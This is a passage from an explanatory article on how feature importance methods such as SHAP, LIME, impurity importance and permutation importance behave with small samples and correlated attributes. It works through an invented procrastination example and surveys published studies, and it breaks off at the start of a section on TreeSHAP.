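# Explaining Predictions of Human Behaviour by Feature Importance: Small Samples and Correlated Attributes

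## What it means to explain a prediction about a person

Feature importance methods score how much each input to a trained model contributes to its predictions. Researchers in psychology, health and education train models to predict whether people will drink, exercise or do well in an exam, then use these methods to report which traits and habits mattered most. Henninger, Debelak and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable machine learning for psychological research*, observe that psychologists typically want to learn which predictors are relevant, and not only to predict. Lavelle-Hill, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Handbook for Psychologists*, warn that identifying relevant predictors is less straightforward and less established with machine-learning models than with traditional statistical ones.

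### From a table of people to a prediction

The data form a table with one row per person (or per person and occasion) and one column per attribute. An attribute, which machine-learning texts call a feature, is one measured fact about a person that the model receives as input, such as a questionnaire score or hours of sleep. Another column records the outcome, which is the behaviour the researchers want to predict. Training is an automatic search for a rule that turns the attributes into predictions close to the recorded outcomes. The resulting rule is the model. To check whether it works for other people, researchers keep some people out of training and measure the model's error on them. When the sample is small, they usually divide it into, say, five groups, train on four, test on the fifth, and repeat until each group has served as the test.

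*Forecasting alcohol lapse risk up to two weeks in advance* (Wyant, Fronk and colleagues, 2026) followed 151 people in early recovery who answered four short smartphone surveys a day for about three months. The researchers computed 285 attributes from the answers, the participants' demographics and the day of the week. The data for their model of lapses in the next 24 hours had 274,179 rows, one for each person and hour. Rows from one person resemble each other, so the team put all of a person's rows in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise, the model could have scored well because it had already been trained on the habits of the people it was tested on. On new people, it gave a higher risk to a window with a lapse than to one without about 91% of the time.

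No real study comes with the true answer attached, so an invented one is useful for checking what importance scores recover. Let the outcome y be the hours of work that a person puts off in a week, and let the truth be

y = 10 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 − x3 + noise

where x1 is impulsivity, x2 is distractibility and x3 is sleep. All three are standardised: the average person scores 0, and one unit is one standard deviation. Assume also that they follow the bell curve. The noise stands for everything about a person's week that the three attributes miss. Its variance is 16, so it typically moves the outcome by about 4 hours either way. Across people the hours have a variance of 31.4, of which the attributes account for 15.4 and the noise for the rest.

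Anna has x1 = 1, x2 = 1 and x3 = −1, which means she is more impulsive and distractible than average and sleeps less. The true formula predicts 10 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 15 hours for her, but her actual week could easily come to 11 or 19 hours.

Impulsivity and distractibility have a correlation of 0.8, and sleep is uncorrelated with both. Correlation measures how closely two attributes move together across people, on a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect straight line. At 0.8, only about one person in nine, or about six in a sample of 50, has scores on the two traits that are more than one standard deviation apart, compared with nearly half if the traits were uncorrelated. These few people are the ones whose hours can show which trait counts for more.

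These numbers are tidier than real ones but not unrealistic. *Association between impulsivity and cognitive capacity decrease is mediated by smartphone addiction* surveyed medical students and found that academic procrastination correlated at 0.52 with attentional impulsivity and at 0.21 with insufficient sleep. Two of the impulsivity scales correlated at 0.58, and attentional impulsivity correlated with insufficient sleep at 0.22, compared with zero in the invented study. Such overlap can change how much a trait appears to matter. In Steel's 2007 meta-analysis of procrastination research, neuroticism correlated with procrastination at 0.33 when the questionnaire counted impulsiveness as part of neuroticism, and at only 0.16 when it did so to a lesser extent.

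### Trees, ensembles of trees and small networks

A decision tree predicts by sorting people through a series of yes-or-no questions about their attributes. Ramos (2025), in *Introducing Machine Learning Models for Psychologists*, describes a tree that first checks whether a social anxiety score is over or under 10.5. To build a tree, the training procedure tries many cut-offs on every attribute and keeps the split that leaves the outcomes within each of the two groups most alike. It then splits each group in the same way until it reaches a set limit on depth or group size. The prediction for a new person is the average outcome of the people in the training data who fall in the same final group, or leaf. In the procrastination example, a split at average impulsivity separates people who put off 12.9 hours on average from people who put off 7.1, and it cuts the variance within groups from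 31.4 to about 23.2. A split at average distractibility reduces the variance equally, so the trait at the top of the tree depends on chance variation in the sample. Lavelle-Hill and colleagues, in the online supplement to their handbook, warn that a small change in the data often produces a very different tree, and that the procedure picks the best immediate split without evaluating the tree that will result.

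A random forest averages the predictions of many trees, often hundreds. Each tree is trained on its own random resample of the people, and each split is chosen from a random subset of the attributes. The trees therefore make different errors, which partly cancel when averaged. A boosted ensemble builds its trees in sequence. The first makes rough predictions, and each later tree adds a small correction by fitting the errors that remain. Ensembles usually predict better than a single tree but are harder to interpret. A reader can follow one diagram with eight leaves but not several hundred diagrams at once, so researchers turn to importance scores.

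A neural network computes its prediction through layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. These curves let the network represent curved relationships and interactions that a plain weighted sum cannot. Training starts from random weights. It then repeatedly computes predictions for the training people, traces the errors back through the layers to find how each weight contributed, and shifts every weight a little to reduce the error. A small network with three inputs, one layer of ten units and a single output has 51 adjustable numbers, while the true formula for Anna's hours has four.

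### Overfitting, and what counts as a small sample

A model with that much freedom can overfit, meaning that it fits the noise in its training data along with the pattern. For example, a tree that keeps splitting until every leaf holds a single training person has zero training error. For a new person, it predicts the hours of one training person. Even if the two had identical attributes, the independent noise in their hours would give an average squared error of 32. Predicting 10 hours for everybody does slightly better, with an average squared error of 31.4.

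The number of people needed depends on the noise and the number of attributes. If a researcher fits an ordinary linear regression to n people from Anna's population, the estimated weight for sleep has a standard error of roughly 4/√n. This is 0.57 with 50 people and 0.13 with 1,000, while the true weight is −1. For impulsivity, the correlation with distractibility multiplies the standard error by 1/√(1 − 0.8²), or 1.67. With 50 people, the standard error is therefore 0.94, nearly half the true weight of 2.

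Extra attributes cause a different problem. Schultz, Joukhadar and colleagues (2021), in *Best practices for supervised machine learning when examining biomarkers in clinical populations*, point out that the risk of misuse rises when researchers can extract an almost unlimited number of variables. If we add 285 unrelated attributes to the procrastination table, the strongest correlation between any of them and the hours will typically be about 0.4 among 50 people, purely by chance. Sleep, which really matters, correlates at 0.18 in the population. For importance scores, a sample is small when chance errors like these are about as large as the differences between the attributes the researcher hopes to rank. By that standard, 50 people is a small sample even for three attributes.

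Adding rows from the same people helps much less than adding new people. The 274,179 rows used by Wyant and colleagues came from 151 participants, 84 of whom reported at least one lapse. The team set its recruitment target with a power calculation for logistic regression because it lacked a validated method for machine-learning models.

### Importance for everyone and importance for Anna

Overall importance is one score per attribute for the whole model. Per-person importance is a set of attributions, each of which is the share of one person's prediction assigned to one attribute. Attributions are easy to calculate for a weighted sum. Molnar's textbook chapter *Methods Overview* describes the calculation, which multiplies the person's value for each attribute by its weight and subtracts the average of that product across people. Under the true formula, Anna's impulsivity contributes 2 hours,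 her distractibility 2 and her short sleep 1, which add up to the difference between her 15 hours and the average of 10.

A common measure of overall importance is the average absolute attribution across everybody. This is about 1.6 hours for each of the two traits and 0.8 for sleep, so sleep ranks last. But for someone with average impulsivity and distractibility who sleeps very little (x3 = −2), the formula predicts 12 hours, and sleep accounts for all of the difference from the average.

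Wyant and colleagues found the same divergence in real data. In their next-day model, past alcohol use had the highest overall importance, but stressful events were the top attribute on most days, despite a small overall score. The scoring method may explain part of this difference. The overall score ignored signs, while each day's top attribute was, by the team's description, the one with the highest signed score. On a quiet day, a long stretch without drinking may greatly lower the predicted risk and still not be the top attribute, because its score is negative.

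### Three questions behind one ranking

Readers tend to treat an importance ranking as showing which attributes this particular model uses, which help to predict the behaviour in the population, and which cause it. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish these three senses of importance by working out what it would mean for an attribute to have no importance in each sense.

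An attribute is unimportant to a model if changing it never changes the model's prediction. Suppose that training on Anna's population produced the rule 10 + 3.6·x1 − x3, which omits distractibility and uses impulsivity as a proxy for it. This rule is nearly as accurate as the true formula, with an average squared error of 17.4 against 16, and it predicts 14.6 hours for Anna instead of 15. A correct explanation of this model gives distractibility zero importance, even though distractibility has the same weight as impulsivity in the formula that generated the data. Raskutti and colleagues give the extreme case, in which two attributes are exact copies of each other. A rule that uses one copy and a rule that averages both make identical predictions for everyone in the population, but the first ignores an attribute that the second depends on.

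How much an attribute helps to predict in the population depends on whether it is used alone or added to the others. Alone, distractibility accounts for 41% of the variance in hours and sleep for 3%. If the researcher already knows everything else about a person, the two are not far apart, since leaving out distractibility raises the squared error by 1.44 and leaving out sleep raises it by 1. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an outcome that occurs when exactly one of two independent coin flips comes up heads. Either flip alone is useless for predicting the outcome, but both together predict it perfectly. Ewald and colleagues stress that no single score can reveal both kinds of association. They also cite a study in which people from industry and science picked methods mostly on superficial grounds,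 such as the year of publication or whether the results matched their intuition.

A cause is an attribute whose alteration would alter the behaviour. *FADO* (Flaxman, Carr and colleagues, 2026) measures an attribute's effect as the average outcome if everyone's value were set to one standard deviation above the mean, minus the average outcome if it were set to one standard deviation below. In Anna's population, people at +1 on impulsivity put off work 7.2 hours longer than people at −1, partly because they are also more distractible. If the formula describes causes and some background factor makes the two traits go together, shifting impulsivity from −1 to +1 would add 4 hours. If impulsivity makes people distractible instead, the same shift would add the full 7.2. If the formula only summarises who puts off work, without describing causes, the shift might add nothing. With a linear formula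 and bell-curve attributes, the table of people looks the same in all three cases, so no score computed from the table and the model can show which is right.

Flaxman and colleagues demonstrated the mismatch on data simulated from small causal diagrams. They trained boosted trees and scored the attributes with SHAP, a family of methods that compute or estimate Shapley values. An attribute's Shapley value is its average effect on the prediction over all orders in which attributes can be revealed. An attribute caused by the outcome got a high score, even though changing it would not have changed the outcome. A cause that affected the outcome only through another measured attribute got a low score.

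Published studies nevertheless infer causes directly from importance scores. *Predicting student academic performance using TabPFN and SHAP* reports an average score of about 11.5 for weekly study time and 5.3 for tutoring, and concludes that study time is the most critical factor influencing exam scores. In *Analysis of the exercise intention-behavior gap among college students*, Cui and Yin (2025) use a SHAP ranking to advise universities on what to change. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), most attribution methods can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state and which hold even less often.

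## How a prediction is divided among a person's attributes

Most trained models do not split into one term per attribute, as a weighted sum does. Suppose that a small neural network, trained on a sample from Anna's population, has in effect learned the rule

10 + 2·x1 + 2·x2 − x3 + 2·x1·x2

The last term is an interaction, which means that impulsivity adds more hours the more distractible a person is. The true formula has no such term, but a chance pattern in a small sample can lead a model to include one. The network predicts 17 hours for Anna instead of 15. It predicts 10 hours for a person who is average on everything, which leaves 7 hours to explain. Two of these come from the interaction and belong to neither trait alone.

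### Revealing the attributes one at a time

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley solved the same problem for partners who earn a profit together, where each partner's contribution depends on who else takes part. Lundberg and Lee (2017) built SHAP on that solution in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replacing the partners with attributes and the profit with the prediction. The calculation starts with all of Anna's attributes hidden and reveals them one by one, recording how much the prediction changes at each step.

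A network needs a number for every input, so hiding an attribute means replacing its value with someone else's. Here the replacement comes from the average person, who scores 0 on every attribute. When only Anna's impulsivity is revealed, the network receives the scores 1, 0 and 0 and predicts 12 hours.

| Attributes revealed | Prediction (hours) |
|---|---|
| none | 10 |
| impulsivity | 12 |
| distractibility | 12 |
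| sleep | 11 |
| impulsivity, distractibility | 16 |
| impulsivity, sleep | 13 |
| distractibility, sleep | 13 |
| all three | 17 |

Three attributes allow six orders, and the change that an attribute makes can depend on what came before it.

| Order of revealing | Impulsivity | Distractibility | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| impulsivity, distractibility, sleep | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| impulsivity, sleep, distractibility | 2 | 4 | 1 |
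| distractibility, impulsivity, sleep | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| distractibility, sleep, impulsivity | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| sleep, impulsivity, distractibility | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| sleep, distractibility, impulsivity | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The trait that comes later is credited with its own 2 hours plus the 2 hours from the interaction. Each trait comes later in half of the orders, so the interaction is divided evenly between them.

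The general formula gives the same result without listing the orders. Let d be the number of attributes and v(S) the prediction when the set S is revealed. The Shapley value of attribute i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain i, and |S| is the number of attributes in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. For Anna's impulsivity, the sum is 1/3·(12 − 10) + 1/6·(16 − 12) + 1/6·(13 − 11) + 1/3·(17 − 13) = 3.

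This is the only division that satisfies four axioms, which *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) calls efficiency, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Efficiency means that the attributions add up to the whole difference, here 3 + 3 + 1 = 17 − 10. Symmetry means that two attributes get the same share if they always change the prediction by the same amount. Dummy means that an attribute gets zero if it never changes the prediction. Linearity means that if a model is the sum of two others, its attributions are the sums of theirs, so the attributions for a random forest are the averages of those for its trees. Lundberg and Lee reach the same formula from a slightly different list, which includes consistency. Consistency means that if a model changes so that an attribute contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its attribution must not fall.

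The axioms determine how to divide the table of predictions among the person's attributes, but not how to fill in the table, which depends on which people's values replace the person's hidden values.

### Compared with whom?

We can also compare Anna with Ben instead of the average person. Ben is as impulsive as Anna but average in distractibility and sleep, and the network predicts 12 hours for him. Revealing Anna's impulsivity changes nothing, because Ben's is the same. Her distractibility adds 4 hours no matter when it is revealed, and her short sleep adds 1. The attributions for impulsivity, distractibility and sleep are therefore 0, 4 and 1, although the network and its prediction for Anna have not changed.

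Researchers normally compare a person with a background sample of many people and average the predictions over the sample. Merrick and Taly prove that this gives the same attributions as comparing the person with each member of the sample separately and averaging the results.

| Background | Average prediction | Impulsivity | Distractibility | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the average person | 10 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
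| Ben | 12 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| both of them | 11 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Anna's whole population | 11.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1 |

An attribute that most of the background shares with the person gets little credit, however much the model depends on it. In one of Merrick and Taly's examples, a model recommends applicants to a moving company only if they are both male and good at lifting. For a man who is good at lifting, being male gets a credit of 0.05 and lifting gets 0.45. The two attributes play the same role in the model, but their credits differ because 90% of the applicants are men and only half are good at lifting.

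*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes the usual attributions as explaining why the model made this prediction rather than its average one. But the model may not predict the average for anyone. The average prediction in Anna's population is 10 hours, for example, but the tree with a single split at average impulsivity predicts either 7.1 or 12.9 hours for each person.

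A researcher can choose a comparison group that suits the question. Merrick and Taly examined a loan application that a model had rejected despite the applicant's high income. When the applicant was compared with all applicants, the number of recently opened accounts received an attribution of 0.10, while credit score, income and the ratio of debt to income each received 0.00. When the applicant was compared only with accepted applicants, those three received 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. Someone who wants to know what separated this applicant from the successful ones needs the second comparison.

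Averaging over a background can also hide an attribute's effect. Anna's sleep adds an hour when she is compared with an average sleeper and subtracts an hour when she is compared with someone who sleeps much less (x3 = −2). If the background is just those two people, the effects cancel and sleep gets an attribution of zero. Merrick and Taly found a real case in a model of hourly bicycle rentals. For one prediction of 210 rentals, the hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 but the largest attribution in more than 60% of the separate comparisons.

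All these calculations are marginal attributions, which fill in hidden attributes without regard to the known ones. Conditional attributions fill them in with values that are plausible given the known ones, and can divide the credit differently when attributes are correlated.

### KernelSHAP and its sampling noise

Three attributes form eight possible sets, or coalitions, while the 285 attributes in the alcohol-lapse model form about 10^86. TreeSHAP uses the structure of decision trees to avoid going through every coalition, but for other models researchers usually have to estimate each attribute's share of the prediction.

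Lundberg and Lee's KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values by linear regression. It draws a sample of coalitions and computes the average prediction for each, with the hidden attributes filled in from the background. It then fits a weighted sum in which each attribute counts as 1 if revealed and 0 if hidden. The fitted weights are the attributions. A coalition of size |S| gets the weight

(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) · |S| · (d − |S|) ]

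where C(d, |S|) is the number of coalitions of that size. With ten attributes, a coalition of one or nine weighs 70 times as much as a coalition of five. The fit must also match the predictions for no attributes and for all of them exactly. If the regression includes every coalition, the fitted weights equal the Shapley values.

If the regression uses only a sample of coalitions, the shares may differ from those it gives with all of them. Suppose the sample for Anna contains only two coalitions, impulsivity alone and distractibility alone, each with a prediction of 12 hours. The regression gives each of these traits 2 hours. Since the three shares must add up to 7 hours, sleep gets the remaining 3 and ranks first instead of last.

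Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, suggested drawing each coalition together with its complement, the set of all the other attributes. In Anna's case this adds distractibility with sleep and impulsivity with sleep, each with a prediction of 13, and the regression returns 3, 3 and 1. This result is exact because the network's attributes interact only in pairs. In general, pairing reduces the error without removing it. Covert and Lee also repeated KernelSHAP 250 times on one prediction of a person's income, and nearly all of the error was random variation between runs rather than systematic bias. For a closely related version of the method, they showed that the variance falls in proportion to the number of sampled coalitions, so halving the typical error takes four times as many. The original method came with no guidance on how many to draw. This noise can make even the top rank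 uncertain. In the experiments of *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings* (2024), the top attribute's rank was not statistically significant at the 5% level for over a quarter of the inputs.

### What a small background does

If the background changes between runs, drawing more coalitions makes attributions more stable only up to a point. *RankingSHAP* (2024), which explains models that rank search results, measured how much attributions varied between runs. The variation kept shrinking as more coalitions were drawn when the background was fixed, but levelled off when each run used a new one.

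Anna's impulsivity gets an attribution of 3 hours when she is compared with the average person and 0 when she is compared with Ben. Across comparisons with everyone in the population, the attribution has a standard deviation of 2.6 hours, so with a random background of 100 people its standard error is 0.26 hours. That is small next to the true attribution of 2.2 hours, but distractibility also has a true attribution of 2.2 hours. The two estimates typically differ by about a quarter of an hour, and either trait can come out ahead, so two independent backgrounds give different rankings of the traits half the time.

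Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of the Effect of Background Data Size*, tested this on a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. The SHAP software's documentation recommends 100 background cases, but published studies use various numbers. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes from 100 to 1,000 cases and used each one to explain the predictions for the same 13,476 patients. When the background grew from 100 to 1,000 cases, the variance of the attributions fell by a factor of about 14 for age and 5 for heart rate.

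The overall rankings were less stable. Yuan and colleagues cut each ranking into quarters and compared the runs in pairs. Corresponding quarters contained mostly the same attributes, with an average overlap of 0.87 at 100 cases and 0.92 at 1,000. The order within quarters varied much more, scoring 0.43 and 0.64 on a scale where 1 means that all neighbouring attributes appear in the same order. The runs agreed more at the top and bottom of the ranking than in the middle. The study used one dataset and one type of network.

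Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran a wider test on four datasets and five types of model. They explained each prediction five times, with a new background of 100 cases each time. They report the most disagreement about the top attribute for a neural network that predicted whether borrowers would fall seriously behind on their debts. All five runs gave the same top attribute for only 32% of the borrowers. The set of top three attributes differed in 49% of comparisons between two runs, and in 19% when the background had 1,600 cases. The attributions themselves changed little between runs, but as with Anna's two traits, small changes were enough to reorder attributes with similar attributions.

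Explanations for the same type of network were more stable on two smaller datasets. The top attribute varied between runs for 11% of people in a diabetes dataset of 392 and for 8% in a credit dataset of 988. On these datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than redrawing the background did. The reverse was true on the two large datasets, which had about 45,000 cases each.

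One common remedy is to cluster the training data and use the cluster centres as the background. Hwang and colleagues found that this made repeated runs agree much better with each other, but their results often differed from those obtained with the full training set. For a decision tree trained on the borrowers' data, the top three attributes differed in 89% of comparisons, against 6% for random backgrounds. The cluster centres are a different comparison group and may not resemble any actual borrower.

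If a study has only 50 participants, the researcher can use all of them as the background. If there are also few enough attributes to include every coalition, repeated runs give identical attributions. But a different sample of 50 participants would form a different background, so the attribution to Anna's impulsivity has a standard error of 0.37 hours even if the network stays the same.

### LIME and the width of a neighbourhood

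LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions around one person. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced it a year before SHAP. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the standard software handles tabular data. The software divides each attribute into quarters, generates 5,000 synthetic people by drawing each attribute independently, and gets the complex model's prediction for each. It then fits a weighted sum to these predictions and gives the coefficients as the explanation. The sum uses only whether each synthetic person falls in the same quarter as Anna on each attribute, and the fit gives more weight to those who share more quarters with her.

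KernelSHAP has the same structure as LIME, but its weights follow from the axioms. Lundberg and Lee point out that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb, so the contributions it assigns may not add up to the prediction.

A setting called the kernel width determines how quickly a synthetic person's weight falls with distance from Anna. Molnar's textbook chapter *LIME* gives the default as 0.75 times the square root of the number of attributes and notes that nobody has a good way to choose the width. The default neighbourhood is hardly local, because a synthetic person who shares none of Anna's quarters still has 41% of the weight of one who shares them all, however many attributes there are.

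The width affects LIME's coefficients whenever the model is not a plain weighted sum. For the invented network, a version of LIME that skips the quarters and uses very many synthetic people gives impulsivity a coefficient of 2 + 2·x2/(1 + w²), where w is the width and x2 is the person's own distractibility. The table shows this coefficient for Anna and for Clara, who is unusually focused (x2 = −2).

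| Width | Anna | Clara |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | −1.2 |
| 1 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 1.3 (default for three attributes) | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.2 | 1.6 |

Depending on the width, impulsivity can appear to reduce Clara's procrastination, have no effect on it or increase it. Explanations with narrow widths describe how the network behaves near her own scores, and those with wide widths come closer to describing its average behaviour across the synthetic population. *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) shows mathematically that some widths can set the coefficient of an important attribute to zero.

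Making the neighbourhood as narrow as possible does not solve the problem, because few synthetic people then carry any weight. In *OptiLIME*'s (2020) experiments, narrower widths made the simple model fit better near the person but made its coefficients vary more from run to run. When *s-LIME* (2022) applied LIME to a random forest trained on wine data, a width of 0.1 produced coefficients of zero.

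Using more synthetic people reduces the random variation. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number grows, although narrow widths can require impractically many. They also prove that the coefficients for a weighted sum are proportional to the true weights, and that attributes that the model doesn't use get zero, apart from sampling noise. However, because the scores are divided into quarters, two people in the same quarters get the same explanation even if their scores differ, and a small change that moves someone across a boundary can alter the explanation completely.

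### From attributions to a ranking

In symbols, the average absolute attribution by which researchers usually rank attributes is

overall importance of attribute j = (1/N) · Σ |φ_j for each person|

where N is the number of people explained. Yuan and colleagues use the sum instead, which gives the same order.

The absolute values are necessary because signed attributions cancel. If the background consists of the same people whose predictions are explained, each attribute's marginal attributions average exactly zero for any model. This is because comparing Ben with Anna gives each attribute the same number of hours as comparing Anna with Ben, but with the opposite sign.

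Taking absolute values loses the direction of an effect. A reader cannot tell from an importance of 1.6 hours whether impulsive people procrastinate more or less, or whether the direction differs between people, as it does for Anna and Clara. Overall importance also mixes the size of an effect with how common it is. If a condition affecting one person in 20 adds 10 hours to the prediction, it gets 9.5 hours for those who have it and −0.5 for everyone else, so its overall importance is 0.95. It would rank below impulsivity, which scores 1.6 under the true formula, although it dominates the predictions for the people it affects. A plot with one dot per person for each attribute would show this group.

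Taking absolute values also keeps random errors from cancelling. If an attribute's true attribution is zero for everyone but KernelSHAP's estimates have a typical error of 0.25 hours, the attribute's overall importance will be about 0.2 hours.

In some tests, the number of people explained matters less than the size of the background. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) compared overall rankings based on 50, 100 or 300 cases with a reference based on up to 600, and found them stable even at the small sizes. On bicycle-rental data, *Confident Feature Ranking* (2023) found that 50 cases left some ranks uncertain. These results are compatible because a ranking can match the reference closely overall even when neighbouring attributes are too similar in importance to separate. Both papers tested models that were already trained, so neither shows that 50 people are enough to train one.

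An average of absolute attributions measures how far an attribute moves the predictions, whether or not it moves them closer to the truth. The network's false interaction raises the attribution of each of Anna's traits from 2 hours to 3 but makes her prediction less accurate. Covert and Lee describe an alternative called SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to the model's accuracy with different sets of attributes. When accuracy is measured on people held out of training, a false interaction like this one would tend to lower the traits' scores.

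## Importance scores taken from trees and neural networks

SHAP and LIME can explain any model because they need only its predictions. Other scores use parts of the model itself, such as the splits of a tree or the weights of a neural network. These scores are usually quicker to compute, but each measures something different.

### What a split gains

Suppose that 10 out of 20 students delay their coursework and a tree has to predict which ones. Gini impurity measures how mixed a group is. If a share p of the group delays, the impurity is

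G = 2·p·(1 − p)

Impurity is 0 when everyone in the group behaves alike and 0.5 when half of them delay, so the 20 students start at 0.5. A split on impulsivity gives a group of 12, of whom 9 delay, and a group of 8, of whom 1 delays. Their impurities are 0.375 and 0.219. The average, weighted by group size, is 12/20 · 0.375 + 8/20 · 0.219 = 0.3125, so the split reduces impurity by 0.1875, which is added to impulsivity's importance score.

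Suppose the tree then splits the group of 12 on distractibility, into 8 students who all delay and 4 students of whom only 1 delays. The impurity of this group falls from 0.375 to 0.125. Only 12 of the 20 students reach this split, so distractibility gains 12/20 · 0.25 = 0.15. An attribute's impurity importance is the sum of its gains in a tree, averaged over the trees if there are many. For a numerical outcome, variance replaces Gini impurity. In Anna's population, for example, the split at average impulsivity has a gain of 8.2 squared hours.

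The gain also depends on where in the tree a split occurs. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, show this with two small models of disease risk. The first predicts a risk of 80 for patients with both fever and a cough, and 0 for everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common and the tree splits on fever first, fever's gain is 400 and cough's is 800. The second model adds 10 points for any patient with a cough. This makes cough the better first split, and when the tree splits on cough first, cough's gain falls to 625 and fever's rises to 800. Cough's importance has dropped even though the model depends on it more. For a patient with both symptoms, cough's Shapley value correctly rises from 30 to 35, while fever's stays at 30.

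### How useless attributes win splits

An attribute with many distinct values gives the training procedure more possible splits to choose from, and the best of many splits can look good by chance. In *Bias in random forest variable importance measures*, Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues (2007) compare this to running many statistical tests and keeping the best result. An attribute with two categories allows one split. One with four unordered categories allows seven, and one with 20 allows more than half a million.

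Among the 20 students, an irrelevant yes-or-no attribute that divides them evenly has about a 2% chance of producing a gain of 0.18 or more, roughly the gain from impulsivity. If each student has a unique code that the software treats as an unordered category, some split on the code always separates the 10 who delay from the 10 who do not. That split produces the full gain of 0.5 but does not help predict whether a new student will delay.

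Strobl and colleagues simulated 120 people with five attributes: one continuous, and four with 2, 4, 10 and 20 categories. When none of the attributes was related to the outcome, impurity importance scores were still strongly biased towards the continuous attribute and those with many categories. The team then related the two-category attribute to the outcome, which occurred in 30% of one group and 70% of the other. Impurity importance still didn't identify this attribute as relevant, and the attribute's average score was only slightly higher than when it was irrelevant. Questionnaire studies often have the same mixture of attributes, such as sex or smoking status alongside age and scale scores.

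Part of the trouble is that the same people choose the splits and then supply the gains. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models* gives a formula for the simpler case in which the splits are fixed in advance:

average importance = importance without noise + (noise variance) · (number of splits on the attribute) / n

*Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) adds that the inflation should be worse when the people in the training data also determine the splits, as they normally do. With 50 people and Anna's noise variance of 16, each split adds 0.32 squared hours. Four splits on an irrelevant attribute would add 1.28, more than the 1 squared hour of variance that sleep accounts for.

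Recruiting more people does not solve this if the trees grow with the sample. A tree with one person per leaf has n − 1 splits, so by the same formula noise adds nearly 16 squared hours in total, whether n is 50 or 1,000. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) shows that the total importance of irrelevant attributes shrinks as the minimum leaf size increases.

*From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) demonstrates the problem with data on Titanic passengers. A random forest used each passenger's ID number, age, sex and class to predict survival. The ID is uninformative about survival, yet it got a sizeable impurity importance, even after Loecher shuffled the IDs. It also got a sizeable SHAP importance, because the forest used it in its predictions.

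Several methods correct impurity importance. Each tree in a random forest usually trains on a resample that leaves out about 37% of the people (the "out-of-bag" cases). *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure* recomputes the gains with these people. *The revival of the Gini importance?* (Nembrini, König and Wright, 2018) removes the bias towards attributes with many possible splits, with almost no extra computation. Loecher compared several scores on 1,000 simulated cases with 50 attributes, five of which mattered. These five had few distinct values, which makes the test hard for impurity importance. It ranked a relevant attribute above an irrelevant one only 10% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, 66% for SHAP and 92% for the best corrected version of impurity importance.

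### Permutation importance

Permutation importance measures how much accuracy the model loses when one attribute's values are shuffled among people. Shuffling breaks the link between the attribute and the outcome but leaves the model unchanged. With K repeated shuffles, the formula is

PI_j = (1/K) · Σ (error after shuffling attribute j) − (error before shuffling)

where the sum runs over the shuffles. Suppose a model has learned the true formula for Anna's population, so that its average squared error is 16. After someone else's impulsivity replaces each person's own, the error rises to 24. Impulsivity therefore has a permutation importance of 8, as does distractibility, while sleep has 2.

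Researchers should compute the score on held-out people. A tree with one training person per leaf makes no errors on its training data, so shuffling any attribute it uses, even an ID number, can only increase its error there. An ID number doesn't help the tree predict held-out people, so shuffling it leaves the error on them unchanged on average. In Loecher's forest, the ID correctly had no permutation importance on the out-of-bag passengers.

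Importance is noisier when measured on held-out people, because there are fewer of them. With 10 held-out people, sleep's importance of 2 has a standard error of about 2.5, no matter how many times the researcher repeats the shuffle. *Multimodal LLM vs. Human-Measured Features for AI Predictions of Autism* gives a real example. Language models rated children's behaviour in home videos, and a classifier used the ratings to predict autism. Eye contact had the highest permutation importance, at 0.081, but with a spread of 0.124. It ranked fifth in the importance scores from a random forest.

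The trees' preference for attributes with many values also affects permutation importance to some extent. In simulations by Strobl and colleagues, irrelevant attributes scored about zero on average, but the scores of those with many categories varied most from sample to sample, so one of them often ranked first by chance. The team recommended a forest that chooses attributes by significance tests, which account for the number of categories, and that samples people for each tree without replacement. The table shows how often the one relevant attribute had the highest permutation importance. Guessing would identify it 20% of the time.

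| How often the outcome occurs in the two groups | Standard forest | Recommended forest |
|---|---|---|
| 45% and 55% | 19% | 37% |
| 40% and 60% | 41% | 73% |
| 35% and 65% | 70% | 94% |
| 30% and 70% | 93% | 99% |

With 120 people, even the better forest often misses a modest effect. All five attributes here were independent. When attributes are correlated, shuffling one also breaks its correlation with the others. *Conditional variable importance for random forests* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2008) identifies this as a further source of bias.

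### Two versions of TreeSHAP

TreeSHAP computes Shapley values for trees quickly. Lundberg and colleagues used it to explain a prediction from 1,000 trees with 100 attributes in 0.08 seconds. The method has two versions, which treat hidden attributes differently.

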